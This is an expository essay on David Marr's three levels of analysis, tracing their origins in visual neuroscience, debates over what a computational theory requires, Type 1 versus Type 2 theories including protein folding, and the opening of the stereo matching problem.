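# Marr's levels of analysis and the claim that computational theory must come first

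## Marr's three levels and the neuroscience they answered

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of question about a system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer or a shop till. The first is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The third is what physical parts carry out that procedure. The standard statement is in *Vision* (Marr, 1982), a book about how a brain or a computer can recover the shapes of things from images.

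David Marr was a British neuroscientist whose first degree was in mathematics. He wrote theories of the cerebellum, neocortex and hippocampus at Cambridge, then worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He died of leukaemia in November 1980, aged 35, and his book *Vision* appeared two years later.

Marr held that the question of what a system computes, and why, has to come before the other two. He thought facts about neurons and their wiring make little sense without an answer to it, much as feathers make little sense to someone who knows no aerodynamics. This ranking is a far stronger claim than the list of three questions, and it is easiest to understand as a reply to the visual neuroscience of about 1970, in which Marr himself had believed.

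### Single neurons and Barlow's dogma

For a long time, electrical recording seemed the best hope of explaining perception. Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the book, traces this work from the 1920s, when Edgar Adrian and his colleagues used new amplifiers to detect the small voltage changes in nerve fibres. They found that the character of a sensation depended on which fibre carried the message, regardless of what had stimulated it. Physiologists took this to mean that the nerves supply the brain with a copy of events at the body's surface, and they left the rest of the explanation to psychologists.

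Better amplifiers then let physiologists record from one neuron at a time. This gave them the idea of a receptive field, the region of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes a cell's firing. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this idea from 1959 onwards to sort the cells of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Marr (1976) summarises their classes in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. A simple cell has a receptive field made of parallel strips, some of which excite the cell and some of which inhibit it, so it responds to a line or edge at one orientation. A complex cell responds to edges and bars over a wider region, and one cannot predict its response by adding up the effects of the parts of its field. A hypercomplex cell seems to respond best where an edge or bar ends.

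In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow recorded from ganglion cells in the frog's retina, the neurons whose fibres carry signals to the brain. One type fired most vigorously when he moved a small black disc, about one degree of visual angle across, rapidly back and forth in its receptive field. When he showed intact frogs such a disc, they turned towards it, jumped and snapped. Barlow inferred that the cells were "bug detectors", and that much of the sensory machinery for feeding might be in the retina rather than deep in the brain.

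In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retina had five classes of ganglion cell, each responding best to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls hearing of this from Keffer Hartline, who had also worked on these cells. He thinks neither of them believed much of it at first. But Barlow and others later found even more types in the rabbit, and by 1972 Charles Gross's group had found what looked like "hand detectors" in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway.

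That year, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* turned this mood into five "speculative dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. Four concern how sensory neurons represent the world: the sensory system uses as few active cells as possible; experience and development match the cells' preferred patterns to regularities in the input; a small selection of high-level cells corresponds to what one perceives; and a high firing rate in such a cell corresponds to high certainty that its pattern is present. Marr attacked the first dogma, which is about explanation.

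Barlow words the claim in two ways that differ more than they seem to. In the paper's abstract, he holds that one has to look at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on the pattern of those interactions. In the body, in a passage that Marr quotes, he goes further. He says that a description of the activity by which a nerve cell influences other cells, and of its response to their influence on it, is complete enough for functional understanding of the nervous system. Barlow argues that nothing else is "looking at" this activity, so it must be the basis for understanding how the brain controls behaviour. He also states the view more bluntly, writing that "the activities of neurons, quite simply, are thought processes".

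A later review, *Neurobiological reduction*, separates a trivial form of this neuron doctrine from a radical one. In the trivial form, neurons implement everything the mind does, but psychological explanations remain independent. In the radical form, the properties of neurons explain what the mind does. The stronger wording of Barlow's first dogma belongs with the radical form. The distinction helps explain Marr's reply, because he accepted the trivial form. He agreed that nothing else is looking at what the cells are doing, but denied that a full description of the cells would therefore be enough to understand what they are for.

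The frog experiments give some reason for doubt. As Marr points out, the frog strictly detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size, not flies. Recording from a cell shows which spots make it fire, but researchers got the word "bug" from watching whole frogs feed and knowing what frogs eat. So even the showpiece of single-cell recording drew on knowledge about the animal's task, though this knowledge was so ordinary that nobody thought of it as a theory.

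### Why Marr lost faith

Marr had shared the enthusiasm. "Truth, I also believed, was basically neural," he writes of those years. His own contribution was a theory of the cerebellum, published in 1969.

The cerebellum has a regular structure. Each of its Purkinje cells receives tens of thousands of inputs from thin parallel fibres and only one, very strong input from a climbing fibre. Marr proposed that the climbing fibre provides a teaching signal. When it fires, the Purkinje cell changes the strength of its connections with parallel fibres, and so learns to recognise the pattern of activity that those fibres carried. By his calculation, each of the 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns and tell them apart from patterns it had not learned. The cerebellum would then be a large, simple memory for motor skills. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, notes that one would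 now call this supervised learning, because an outside teacher supplies the right answer.

A decade later, Marr thought something like this might well be correct, and evidence was accumulating that the cerebellum takes part in learning motor skills. But he was disappointed by how little followed from the theory. Someone programming a mechanical arm could infer from it that a versatile arm will at some point need a very large and rather simple memory, but not why, or what to put in that memory. Sejnowski similarly complains that these simple memory models leave aside the central issue of how the inputs and outputs represent information. One could know every connection in such a device and still not know which patterns it should learn in order to pour a glass of water.

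Marr thought the visual physiologists were in the same position. He imagined finding a grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would show that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how to build it from the outputs of the cells before it. By his test, people who understood how to detect a hand should be able to write a program that does it, but the discovery of hand detectors had not enabled anyone to write one.

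Marr also had a historical argument. He writes that the 1970s produced no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s. Hubel and Wiesel concentrated on anatomy, Barlow moved to psychophysics (the measurement of what people can perceive), and no new study worked out the function of the visual cortex. This is the weaker of his two arguments. It is the judgment of one participant with a rival programme, and he concedes that it is hard to say precisely why the progress stopped. Progress can stop for lack of better instruments as easily as for lack of a theory. His argument from the mechanical arm is harder to dismiss, because there he had a theory, assumed it was true, and still found that it left out the main thing.

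Marr went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Marvin Minsky had gathered people and a powerful computer, because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to try to do it. The task turned out to be enormously difficult. In real images, an edge that matters for the shape of an object may produce no visible change in brightness, textured surfaces produce many false edges, and an edge that is clear at one point often fades out a little further along. Physiologists had spoken of edge detectors as if edges were simply present in the image for a cell to respond to.

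Most early vision programs relied on tricks. Marr found a better model in Edwin Land and John McCann's work on colour, which began with the definite problem of separating changes in a surface's reflectance from changes in the light falling on it. Illumination usually changes gradually across a scene while reflectance often changes sharply, so Land and McCann filtered out the gradual changes and kept the rest. Marr later rejected this as an account of human colour vision, but he kept its form of explanation, which makes the purpose of a method clear before treating neurons as one way of carrying it out. Neither physiology nor psychophysics had supplied that kind of analysis. He thought both only described the behaviour of cells or of people.

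### The three levels

Marr's computational level, which he also calls the computational theory, specifies what a system computes and explains why that computation is appropriate for the task. The computation is a mapping from one kind of information to another. Explaining why it is appropriate requires showing that the task demands this mapping rather than some other.

The algorithmic level covers how the input and output are represented and the step-by-step procedure (the algorithm) that turns one into the other. The implementational level covers how neurons, transistors or other physical components implement the representations and the algorithm.

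Marr defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. By "formal" he means only that the system has symbols and rules for combining them. His example is numerals. The decimal numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is 3 × 10 + 7 × 1, while the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1, a sum of powers of two. In Roman numerals, the same number is written XXXVII.

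All three represent the same number, but each makes different facts about it easy to see. In decimal, you can easily tell whether a number is a power of ten, because it is then a 1 followed by zeros, but it is harder to tell whether it is a power of two. The reverse is true in binary. Any representation therefore makes some information easy to use and obscures other information, which may then be hard to recover.

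### The cash register

Marr's worked example is the till at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, the till performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, for example (3, 4) to 7. This is true regardless of how the numbers are written or what the machine is made of.

Why addition, though? A till could multiply the prices. Marr's answer is that our sense of a fair bill already contains the choice, and he spells it out as four rules:

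1. If you buy nothing, you pay nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying just the something.
2. The order in which you hand over the goods makes no difference to the total.
3. If you split the goods into two piles and pay for each pile separately, the total stays the same.
4. If you buy an item and return it for a refund, you have spent nothing.

Multiplication does not fit the rules, because any price times zero is zero, so buying a loaf and nothing else would make the loaf free. The rules correspond to properties of addition: adding zero changes nothing, order does not matter (commutativity), grouping does not matter (associativity), and every number has an inverse that cancels it. Marr writes that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions define addition.

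Strictly, Marr claims a little too much, because his four rules don't single out addition. A till that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and charges the cube root of the result also obeys all four, yet it would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. One more rule repairs the argument: an item priced at one cent raises any bill by exactly one cent. Any price in whole cents can then be treated as a series of one-cent items, which the rule about piles lets you ring up one by one, so the till must add. Marr is still right that requirements on the task can determine what a device should compute before anyone opens it, but someone has to check whether the requirements are sufficient.

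Now the machine has to run, and so it needs numerals and a procedure. Take the sum of thirty-seven and twenty-five.

To add 37 and 25 in decimal, one writes 37 above 25 and starts at the right. The 7 and 5 make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The 3, the 2 and the carried 1 make 6, so the answer is 62.

In binary the same sum is 100101 plus 011001. The procedure again starts at the right, but it carries when a column reaches two. The two 1s in the rightmost column give 0, with 1 carried into the next column, where both digits are 0. No other column reaches two, so the answer is 111110, which is 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, or sixty-two.

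Column addition doesn't work with Roman numerals, because a symbol's position does not indicate which power of ten it counts. Instead, you can add XXXVII and XXV by combining their symbols and sorting them by size, which gives XXXXXVVII. You then trade the two Vs for an X, which makes six Xs, and trade five of those for an L. The result is LXII, which is sixty-two again.

The theory of addition is the same in all three cases and does not determine which numerals to use. The numerals narrow the choice of procedure but still leave more than one option. With decimal numerals, one could also count up 25 steps from 37, which is slower but gives the same answer. Marr notes that engineers choose between such procedures on grounds like speed, robustness against small errors in the data, or whether the steps must run one after another or can run in parallel.

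The same algorithm can be carried out in different physical materials. A child who adds from right to left on paper, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm that the wires and transistors in the till carry out. Marr also gives the example of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), which has a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose. Many people have written it as a computer program, but W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. Marr called the result a "monstrously ungainly engine", but it worked.

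Each level leaves a limited choice of how to carry it out at the level below. Electronic parts suit binary numerals, but shoppers want decimal prices, so an engineer must either convert between the two or accept less efficient decimal circuits. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has some ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires take few resources and grow in three dimensions. A procedure with many parallel steps is therefore a more natural choice for a brain. Marr describes the levels as coupled, "but only loosely".

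In practice, the scheme helps match a phenomenon with the right kind of explanation. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by physical mechanism. So is the fact that a suitable mixture of three primary colours can match any colour, which follows from our having three types of cone in the retina. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but an explanation that mentioned only the network would satisfy hardly anyone, because it would leave out the fact that the flat drawing fits two different solid cubes.

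### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Marr's levels of analysis are different questions about the same thing. People often picture them as a scale of sizes, with the mind at the top, circuits in the middle and molecules at the bottom, but those are levels of organisation, meaning parts within wholes.

The retina illustrates the difference between levels of organisation and levels of analysis. Its levels of organisation run from molecules to cells to the retina itself, and then to the visual system that contains it. Levels of analysis are different questions about the same retina, such as what it computes. Marr's answer to that question is ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, given as a brightness value at every point, and G is a bell-shaped blur. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which applies the same local calculation all over the image, and ∇² is the Laplacian, a second derivative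 in two dimensions.

Poggio (1981) gives the reason for this computation in *Marr's Approach to Vision*. Sharp changes in brightness are the best signs in an image of physical changes in a surface, such as the boundary of an object. The second derivative of brightness crosses zero at a sharp change, and the blur sets the scale at which to look for these crossings.

At the algorithmic level, one way to approximate this result is to subtract a broad blur of the image from a narrow one. Physiologists describe the receptive fields of ganglion cells in much the same way, with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. The implementational level includes the ganglion cells and the wiring behind them, as well as a silicon chip that Graham Nudd built at the Hughes Research Laboratories for Marr's group. The chip carries out the same calculation at the speed of television pictures.

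One can ask the same three questions about a single ganglion cell or the whole visual cortex. Each of Marr's levels of analysis can therefore apply at different levels of investigation, and Sejnowski describes progress in brain modelling as the use of all three at many such levels.

Seen this way, Barlow and Marr were partly arguing past each other. In his abstract, Barlow identifies cells and their interactions as the right level of organisation to study. Marr could agree and still object that a question was missing. Marr sometimes blurs the distinction himself. To illustrate different levels of explanation for the retina, he contrasts his own interest in the formula it computes with the interests of a physiologist, who wants to know how the retina computes it, and of a receptor chemist. Both ask a different question from Marr's, but the chemist also studies a smaller part of the retina.

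### From three levels to four and back

The confusion goes back to the scheme's origin as a list of levels of organisation. Its first version came from Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio's research on houseflies in Tübingen. A fly chasing another fly steers by the target's angle in its visual field and the speed at which that angle changes, and Reichardt and Poggio worked out equations that give the turning force from these two quantities. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that their 1976 paper distinguished three levels: single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole organism.

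Poggio and Marr discussed the matter at length in the spring of 1976, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation at the top of the list of levels. Poggio thinks he was right. The top level had been the largest thing under study, and it became a different question about that thing. A description of behaviour records that the fly turns towards a moving spot, while a computational theory has to explain what the turning is good for and why this rule achieves it. The rule lets a fly intercept another fly a few inches away, which it needs to do when pursuing a mate. The rule fails for an elephant a hundred yards away, but that matters very little to a fly.

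Poggio also regrets something that nearly vanished in the process. He and Reichardt had stressed that one must study a nervous system at all levels simultaneously, and that insights at higher levels help one to ask the right questions and do the right experiments lower down. (He has since proposed adding further levels above computation.)

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) describe four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that implement it, the mechanisms to which one commits an algorithm, and the hardware. In their account the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms.

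Marr's working paper of August 1976 illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal up into waves of different frequencies. The mathematics is the same however one computes it. One would use a serial procedure called the fast Fourier transform if one had fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, but would compute it optically, in parallel, with a laser and photographic plates. In this scheme, adders and memories are mechanisms, and the transistors inside them are hardware. Marr classes his cerebellum theory as a theory of a particular mechanism, associative memory, which did not show how to use that mechanism to carry out a motor skill.

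By 1982 the separate level for mechanisms was gone. The working paper suggests a likely reason. In it, Marr admits that the distinction between algorithms and mechanisms is "rather subtle", because the form of an algorithm can tightly constrain the mechanism, and vice versa. The middle of the three remaining levels now covered both representation, which the names of the original four had not mentioned, and algorithm. The people who drew up the levels don't seem to have cared much about their number or exact borders. Poggio, writing in the year after Marr's death, calls the three levels "not hard and fast divisions" and credits Herbert Simon and especially Leon Harmon with a similar view before them. But he insists that no explanation is complete unless it runs all the way from the computational theory to the implementation.

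## What counts as a computational theory

The computational theory of the cash register is easy to state because everybody already knows what addition is. Vision scientists don't start with a known function. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr asks not only what is computed and why, but also that the constraints on the task define the operation uniquely and, for vision, that they be "generally true of the world". Vision has to work out what the world is like from images, and an image alone rarely contains enough information to do that.

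Shimon Ullman, a student and later a colleague of Marr's, gave a clear example in 1979. When you watch an object turn, its points move across a flat image, and infinitely many arrangements of points in depth could produce the same movements. As Egan (2017) describes it in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Ullman thought the visual system computes a function that takes three different views of four points that do not all lie in one plane, and returns the only rigid arrangement that fits every view. This suits the task because most objects keep their shape as they move, so the rigid arrangement is usually the real one. The same function would fail for a curtain blowing in the wind. A computational theory therefore needs a mapping, a reason why the mapping suits the task, and some fact about the world that makes the reason true.

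### Descriptions that fall short

A table of inputs and outputs contains only part of the mapping. For example, a network in the brainstem keeps the eyes pointing where they last moved. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain presumably stores the eyes' position. As Egan describes it, the network receives brief signals about the eyes' velocity and produces a lasting signal about their position. A physiologist could record many pairs of these signals. A velocity of 100 degrees a second shifts the position signal by 5 degrees if it lasts a twentieth of a second, and by 10 degrees if it lasts a tenth. But a table of these pairs can't be used to look up the output for an input that isn't in it. Once someone notices that the network adds up velocity over time, which mathematicians call integration, one function covers all the pairs,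 and a theorist can use it to predict outputs that nobody has recorded.

That still leaves out the reason. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, find it outside the network, in the movement of the eye itself: the distance an eye has turned is the integral of its velocity. A network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would leave the eyes pointing at the wrong place. (This theory owed a good deal to circuit data. Theorists inferred integration after recordings had shown what goes into the network and what comes out.)

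Marr complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had for far too long treated a program that performs a task as a theory of the task. Such a program seems to improve on a table because it gives an output for every input it accepts, but often the only way to find out whether it could handle a new case was to run it. In a later chapter of *Vision*, Marr remarks that the individual machine instructions of a program for the fast Fourier transform are useless for understanding the transform. A reader needs comments to understand the code, and the explanation is then in those comments.

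Marr did not consider property lists a theory of how to represent knowledge, although some researchers did. A property list is a device in the programming language LISP that stores facts as pairs, such as "colour" and "red". Marr found it meaningless to ask what a property list can and cannot represent, because one can use it to represent anything, so choosing it does not commit a researcher to any claim about knowledge.

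Chess is a harder case. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of the game but hardly describes the problem of reaching it. It also lacks the logic of a strategy for carrying out the computation, which his summary of the computational level includes. Exhaustive search provides that logic by following every possible line of play to its end, then choosing a move that secures the best result the opponent cannot prevent. Marr admits in a footnote that this is a computational theory which could in principle solve chess. It has a mapping and a good reason for it, and the rules of the game fix what counts as the best result.

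But nobody could play chess that way, because there are far too many lines to follow. Marr wanted a theory that applies to some class of games, and evidence that people play games in that class. This adds a condition missing from his other requirements, that the system under study really computes the function. He left it to judgement how much a theory must say about the problem, much as mathematicians judge whether a result amounts to a substantial new theorem. This didn't bother him, though it means that sensible people can disagree about whether a description counts.

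### A cell that computes a derivative

Marr never gave a systematic account of the computational level, and philosophers have read him in several incompatible ways. The differences are easiest to see with a cell that computes a derivative.

Suppose six neighbouring receptors register brightness values of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, with a peak where dark meets light. Taking differences again gives 0, 40, −40 and 0, which crosses zero at the same place. Now suppose the brightness rises steadily from 10 to 60 in steps of 10, as it might across an evenly shaded wall. Every first difference is 10, so a cell that computes first differences responds all along the wall, even though the wall has no edge.

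Marr points out that Hubel and Wiesel's definition of simple cells, taken literally, means the cells would signal something like this first derivative. Finding an edge also requires locating the peak, or the zero-crossing in the second derivative. Yet people had thought of these cells as linear filters and feature detectors at the same time, which Marr calls "criminal, intellectually". Even a zero-crossing is only a fact about the image. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel quote his warning that we have "no right to call these edges" unless we can say why.

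On what Shagrir and Bechtel call the standard reading, the computational level only names the task a cell takes part in, such as turning light intensities into edges, and explanation starts at the algorithmic level. They object that this would make the computational level trivial, because physiologists knew that photoreceptors respond to light and that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr offered a theory of either.

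Frances Egan takes the derivative itself to be the core of the theory. People understood this function well before anyone applied it to vision, and we can describe it without mentioning light or eyes. Egan considers this its great advantage, because a theorist who recognises the function can use everything mathematicians know about it, including existing algorithms to test. In her view, talk of what the cell represents, such as light intensities, is a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain.

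Shagrir and Bechtel think the derivative specifies only what the cell computes. The reason why it computes this is the fact Poggio cited for the retina, that sharp changes in brightness in our surroundings often mark the boundaries of objects. In a world where each surface faded gradually into the next and brightness jumped at random places in the middle of surfaces, the cell would compute the same derivative, but this would not help anyone detect edges.

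These views are fairly close. Egan agrees that computing this function helps an animal to see only in some environments, and she counts general facts about the environment as part of Marr's top level. The remaining dispute is whether a cell's place in the world helps to determine which function it computes. Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what the states represent does determine this. Suppose a cell subtracts one receptor's signal from its neighbour's. The result is a difference between two intensities if the signals stand for light intensity, but the logarithm of a ratio if they stand for the logarithm of intensity. Egan could answer that the cell computes subtraction in both cases.

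Shagrir and Bechtel's reading of Marr is better supported, since he writes that the top level concerns what a device does "and why". But they go further than he did in holding that the explanation works because relations inside the brain mirror relations in the world, as the integrator mirrors the relation between an eye's velocity and its position. Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that Marr never discusses this explicitly. What he wrote requires only the weaker claim that some fact about the environment makes the function suitable.

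Marr compared a computational theory to Noam Chomsky's theory of linguistic competence. Competence is what speakers know about the structure of their language, while performance is what they do with it when they talk and listen, including stopping mid-sentence. Marr wrote that a competence theory of English syntax was "precisely what I mean by a computational theory". Terry Winograd, who had written a well-known program that used English to talk about toy blocks, criticised Chomsky's theory because one could not run it backwards on a computer to analyse sentences. Marr rejected this criticism because finding an algorithm is a separate job from stating what the algorithm should deliver. Applied to the cell, the comparison would make the exact derivative the standard, and any noise or saturation in the cell's response would count as performance.

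But Marr also says that Chomsky's theory is concerned solely with *what* the structure of a sentence should be. It doesn't explain why English should have that structure or what the structure is good for, so by Marr's own definition it is only half a computational theory. He seems to have been less strict about the "why" than Shagrir and Bechtel would like, at least outside vision.

### Gibson, Warren and the goal of vision

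Poggio thought any facts about the environment that a computational theory rests on could come from general knowledge, such as that the world consists mainly of solid objects. Shagrir and Bechtel think finding them is harder than that, and often requires studying how an animal uses its surroundings. They draw on James Gibson, an American psychologist who Marr said had perhaps come nearer than anyone to a computational theory of perception. Gibson had asked how we get constant perceptions from continually changing sensations, and Marr thought this was exactly the right question.

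Gibson's best-known work came out of pilot training in the Second World War. In *Information Is Where You Find It*, Warren (2021) describes how Gibson and his colleagues mounted a camera in the nose of an aeroplane and traced how the image flowed outwards during a landing glide. A point on the ground moves through the visual field at an angular speed of V sin β / d, where V is the plane's speed, d is the distance to the point, and β is the angle between the point and the direction of travel. Straight ahead, β is zero, so the angular speed is also zero. The one point that stays still therefore marks where the plane is heading, and a pilot can steer by keeping it on the runway.

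Gibson thought the nervous system somehow "resonates" to regularities like this one. He wrote that the rigidity of an object that moves without changing shape "is specified" in the light. Marr replied, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" He thought Gibson had failed to see that detecting such a regularity is an information-processing problem, and had vastly underrated its difficulty. Ullman's theory supplies what was missing by stating how many views of how many points one needs to recover a rigid shape. The steering example has a similar gap. Warren notes that the visual system extracts the information even though eye rotations complicate the flow on the retina, which leaves open Marr's question of how it does so. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* partly answers that question by putting Gibson's theory into mathematical form and using it to pick out and track objects by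 computer.

The reply from Gibson's side is that Marr might have chosen the wrong goal for vision. Warren (2012), in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, holds that Marr borrowed much of the computational level from Gibson, including the idea that one must understand the goal of vision, the natural constraints and the available information before describing any mechanism. Marr took the goal of human vision to be recovering the shapes and layout of things from images. Warren thinks vision keeps an animal in contact with the properties that matter for what it does, such as whether a gap is wide enough to pass through, and he denies that its function is to reconstruct a true description of the physical world.

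His example of an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, makes the argument concrete, though it isn't about vision. The fish surrounds itself with a weak electric field, and a nearby object casts an electric "shadow" on its skin. The shadow is wider if the object is larger or further away, so the fish can't judge distance from width alone. Gerhard von der Emde and his colleagues found that the shadow's peak strength divided by the steepness of its edge is proportional to distance for most objects, whatever their size, shape or material. When they trained fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, this ratio closely predicted the choices. The rule fails for perfect metal spheres, which are rare in African rivers. A sphere 3 cm away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and the fish misjudge spheres by the predicted amount.

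This is a computational theory by Marr's definition because it includes a mapping from shadow to distance, a reason why the fish needs it, and a fact about the fish's surroundings that makes it work. Warren's reply is therefore consistent with the definition, and the dispute is about which task human vision performs.

Marr thought vision served different purposes in different animals. His example was a jumping spider that looks for a red V on the back of whatever is in front of it. If it sees one, it has found a mate, and otherwise perhaps a meal. But he had some evidence that human vision provides information about shape itself. In 1973, he heard the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington describe patients with damage to the parietal lobe. Those with right-side damage could recognise a water pail seen from the side, but vehemently denied that a view from above could be a view of a pail.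 Patients with left-side damage often could not name an object or say what it was for, yet they could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an unusual angle.

These patients are good evidence that the brain can work out an object's shape without knowing its use, but they do not show that vision in general is for working out shape. Anatomists and psychologists later distinguished two streams of processing beyond the first visual area of the cortex, and Shagrir and Bechtel cite evidence from David Milner and Melvyn Goodale that one of them serves to identify possibilities for action. That suggests vision has at least two tasks, one of which looks rather like Gibson's. However, *A computational and evolutionary perspective on the role of representation* (1994) argues that reconstruction remains a promising framework for general-purpose vision. Marr's requirements cannot settle what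 vision is for, because a theory can meet all of them for a task that the system doesn't have.

### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Marr also doubted that every task has a computational theory. In his 1977 paper, he says a problem has a Type 1 theory when one can state what to compute, and why, separately from any algorithm. It has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at the same time, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". The shortest description of what such a system does is then a list of the processes and how they affect one another.

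He saw this division as a spectrum, with problems falling anywhere along it. Physicists can usually study electrical forces without worrying about gravity, because the two act independently, but some processes involve several influences of roughly equal importance. His own theory of three-dimensional shape, which describes objects by something like stick figures, was relatively clean, but it depended on separating a figure from its background. He suspected that this separation was a mixture of subproblems, and that evolution had equipped us with many facts about how matter holds together, which researchers would have to sort out one by one.

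Researchers can easily mistake one type for the other, and both mistakes are harmful. Someone who too readily accepts a large, clumsy program as the best available theory can bury the decisions that would have led to a clean theory under the small administrative decisions that every program needs. Marr thought most work in artificial intelligence up to then ran this risk. He judged the results harshly because the only virtue of a Type 2 theory may be that it works, and many of these programs worked poorly or did not exist yet.

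The opposite mistake is to insist on a clean theory where there isn't one. Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in the statistics of single points or of pairs of points. This rule was compact and fitted a lot of data. But Julesz also found textures with different pair statistics that people cannot tell apart. These textures do not contradict his rule, which gives only a necessary condition, but they show that the condition is not sufficient. Marr's own explanation used a collection of untidy grouping processes, with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical and horizontal arrangements. He thought people should not be too distressed by that. He was more worried that they would mistake a neat approximation for a deep principle and look for it elsewhere in the brain.

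Marr suspected English syntax might be such a case. Speakers must turn a structure that is not inherently one-dimensional into a single string of words, and the rules of grammar might be convenient conventions for doing so. He writes that an abstract theory of syntax "may be an illusion", although a few pages earlier he offers Chomsky's theory of syntax as his model of a computational theory.

There is no general test for whether a problem has a Type 1 theory. Finding such a theory shows that it does, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, since someone else might find it later. The claim that a given task has a computational theory is therefore very hard to refute.

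### Protein folding and AlphaFold

Marr's most promising candidate for a Type 2 theory was "the problem of predicting how a protein will fold". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Marr argued that as the chain moves in fluid, only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. He thought the best work at the time was Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel's brute-force simulation, which modelled the chain in some detail, including random jostling by heat, and ran until the chain settled.

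His phrase covers two problems. One is to predict the final shape from the amino acid sequence. The other is to explain how the chain reaches that shape: which parts come together early, which intermediate shapes it passes through, and how long this takes.

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape. In a blind contest in 2020, its second version predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them. It had learned from known structures, and it also used the sequences of related proteins. It does not simulate the chain's movements through the fluid, so the method Marr favoured is not the only way to predict a shape.

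It is less clear that this makes shape prediction a Type 1 problem. Christian Anfinsen's hypothesis that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy already gave biochemists a compact statement of the mapping in Marr's day. Like exhaustive search in chess, it identifies an answer in principle without making it practical to find. AlphaFold finds answers using many millions of adjustable numbers, which were set during training to reduce the error on known structures. That objective is about as informative as "take the opponent's king" is in chess. On the face of it, AlphaFold is a Type 2 result that passes Marr's test, because it works.

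Part of its success, though, rests on a regularity we can state in a sentence. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other across related proteins, so correlated changes are a clue to which parts of the chain touch. This fact about the world explains why a certain mapping suits the task, much as rigidity does for Ullman's theory. The network may contain more such facts that nobody has extracted.

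We learn little from this about how the chain folds. A regularity in the evolutionary record helps predict the shape, but the chain folds under physical forces alone, unaffected by its relatives' sequences. Marr's argument was about those forces and how different ones are decisive at different times. One can predict that a marble will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl without knowing the path it takes. Similarly, AlphaFold can predict final shapes accurately even if the folding process has no simpler description than the full set of interactions.

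## Stereo vision: one theory of the task, two algorithms

Marr counted stereo vision, the perception of depth from differences between the two eyes' images, among the problems that already had a Type 1 theory. He and Poggio worked out what the task requires, published an algorithm for it in 1976, and proposed a very different algorithm three years later without changing the theory. Their work is a good test of the claim in Marr's 1977 paper that a problem's computational theory, once established, "never has to be done again", and that this is what makes progress in artificial intelligence possible.

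### The matching problem

If you hold up a finger and close each eye in turn, the finger seems to jump against the background. Disparity is the difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images, expressed as an angle.

Marr works out the geometry in *Vision*. The lines of sight from the two eyes to a point straight ahead meet at an angle of about δ/l, where δ is the distance between the eyes and l is the distance to the point. Two points at distances l and l′ therefore differ in disparity by δ/l − δ/l′. If the eyes are 6.5 cm apart, points 1 m and 1.1 m away differ by about 20 minutes of arc, a third of a degree. At 10 m, the same 10 cm gap produces a difference of less than a quarter of a minute.

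This trigonometry is easier than finding which point in the left image shows the same spot on the same surface as a given point in the right image. Julesz showed in 1960 that people can match points this way without first recognising objects. He used random-dot stereograms. To make one, you fill a square with random dots, copy it, shift a central patch of the copy slightly to one side, and fill the gap with fresh dots. Either image alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees one of them, the patch stands out in depth. People can therefore match the images even though neither contains a recognisable object and every black dot looks like every other.

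Suppose one row contains four evenly spaced dots, labelled L1 to L4 in the left image and R1 to R4 in the right. Any left dot could match any right dot, which gives 16 possible pairs, of which at most four are correct. In general, n dots in each image give n² possible pairs, of which at most n are correct. With a thousand dots in each image, there are a million possible pairs, and at least 999,000 of them are what Marr calls false targets.

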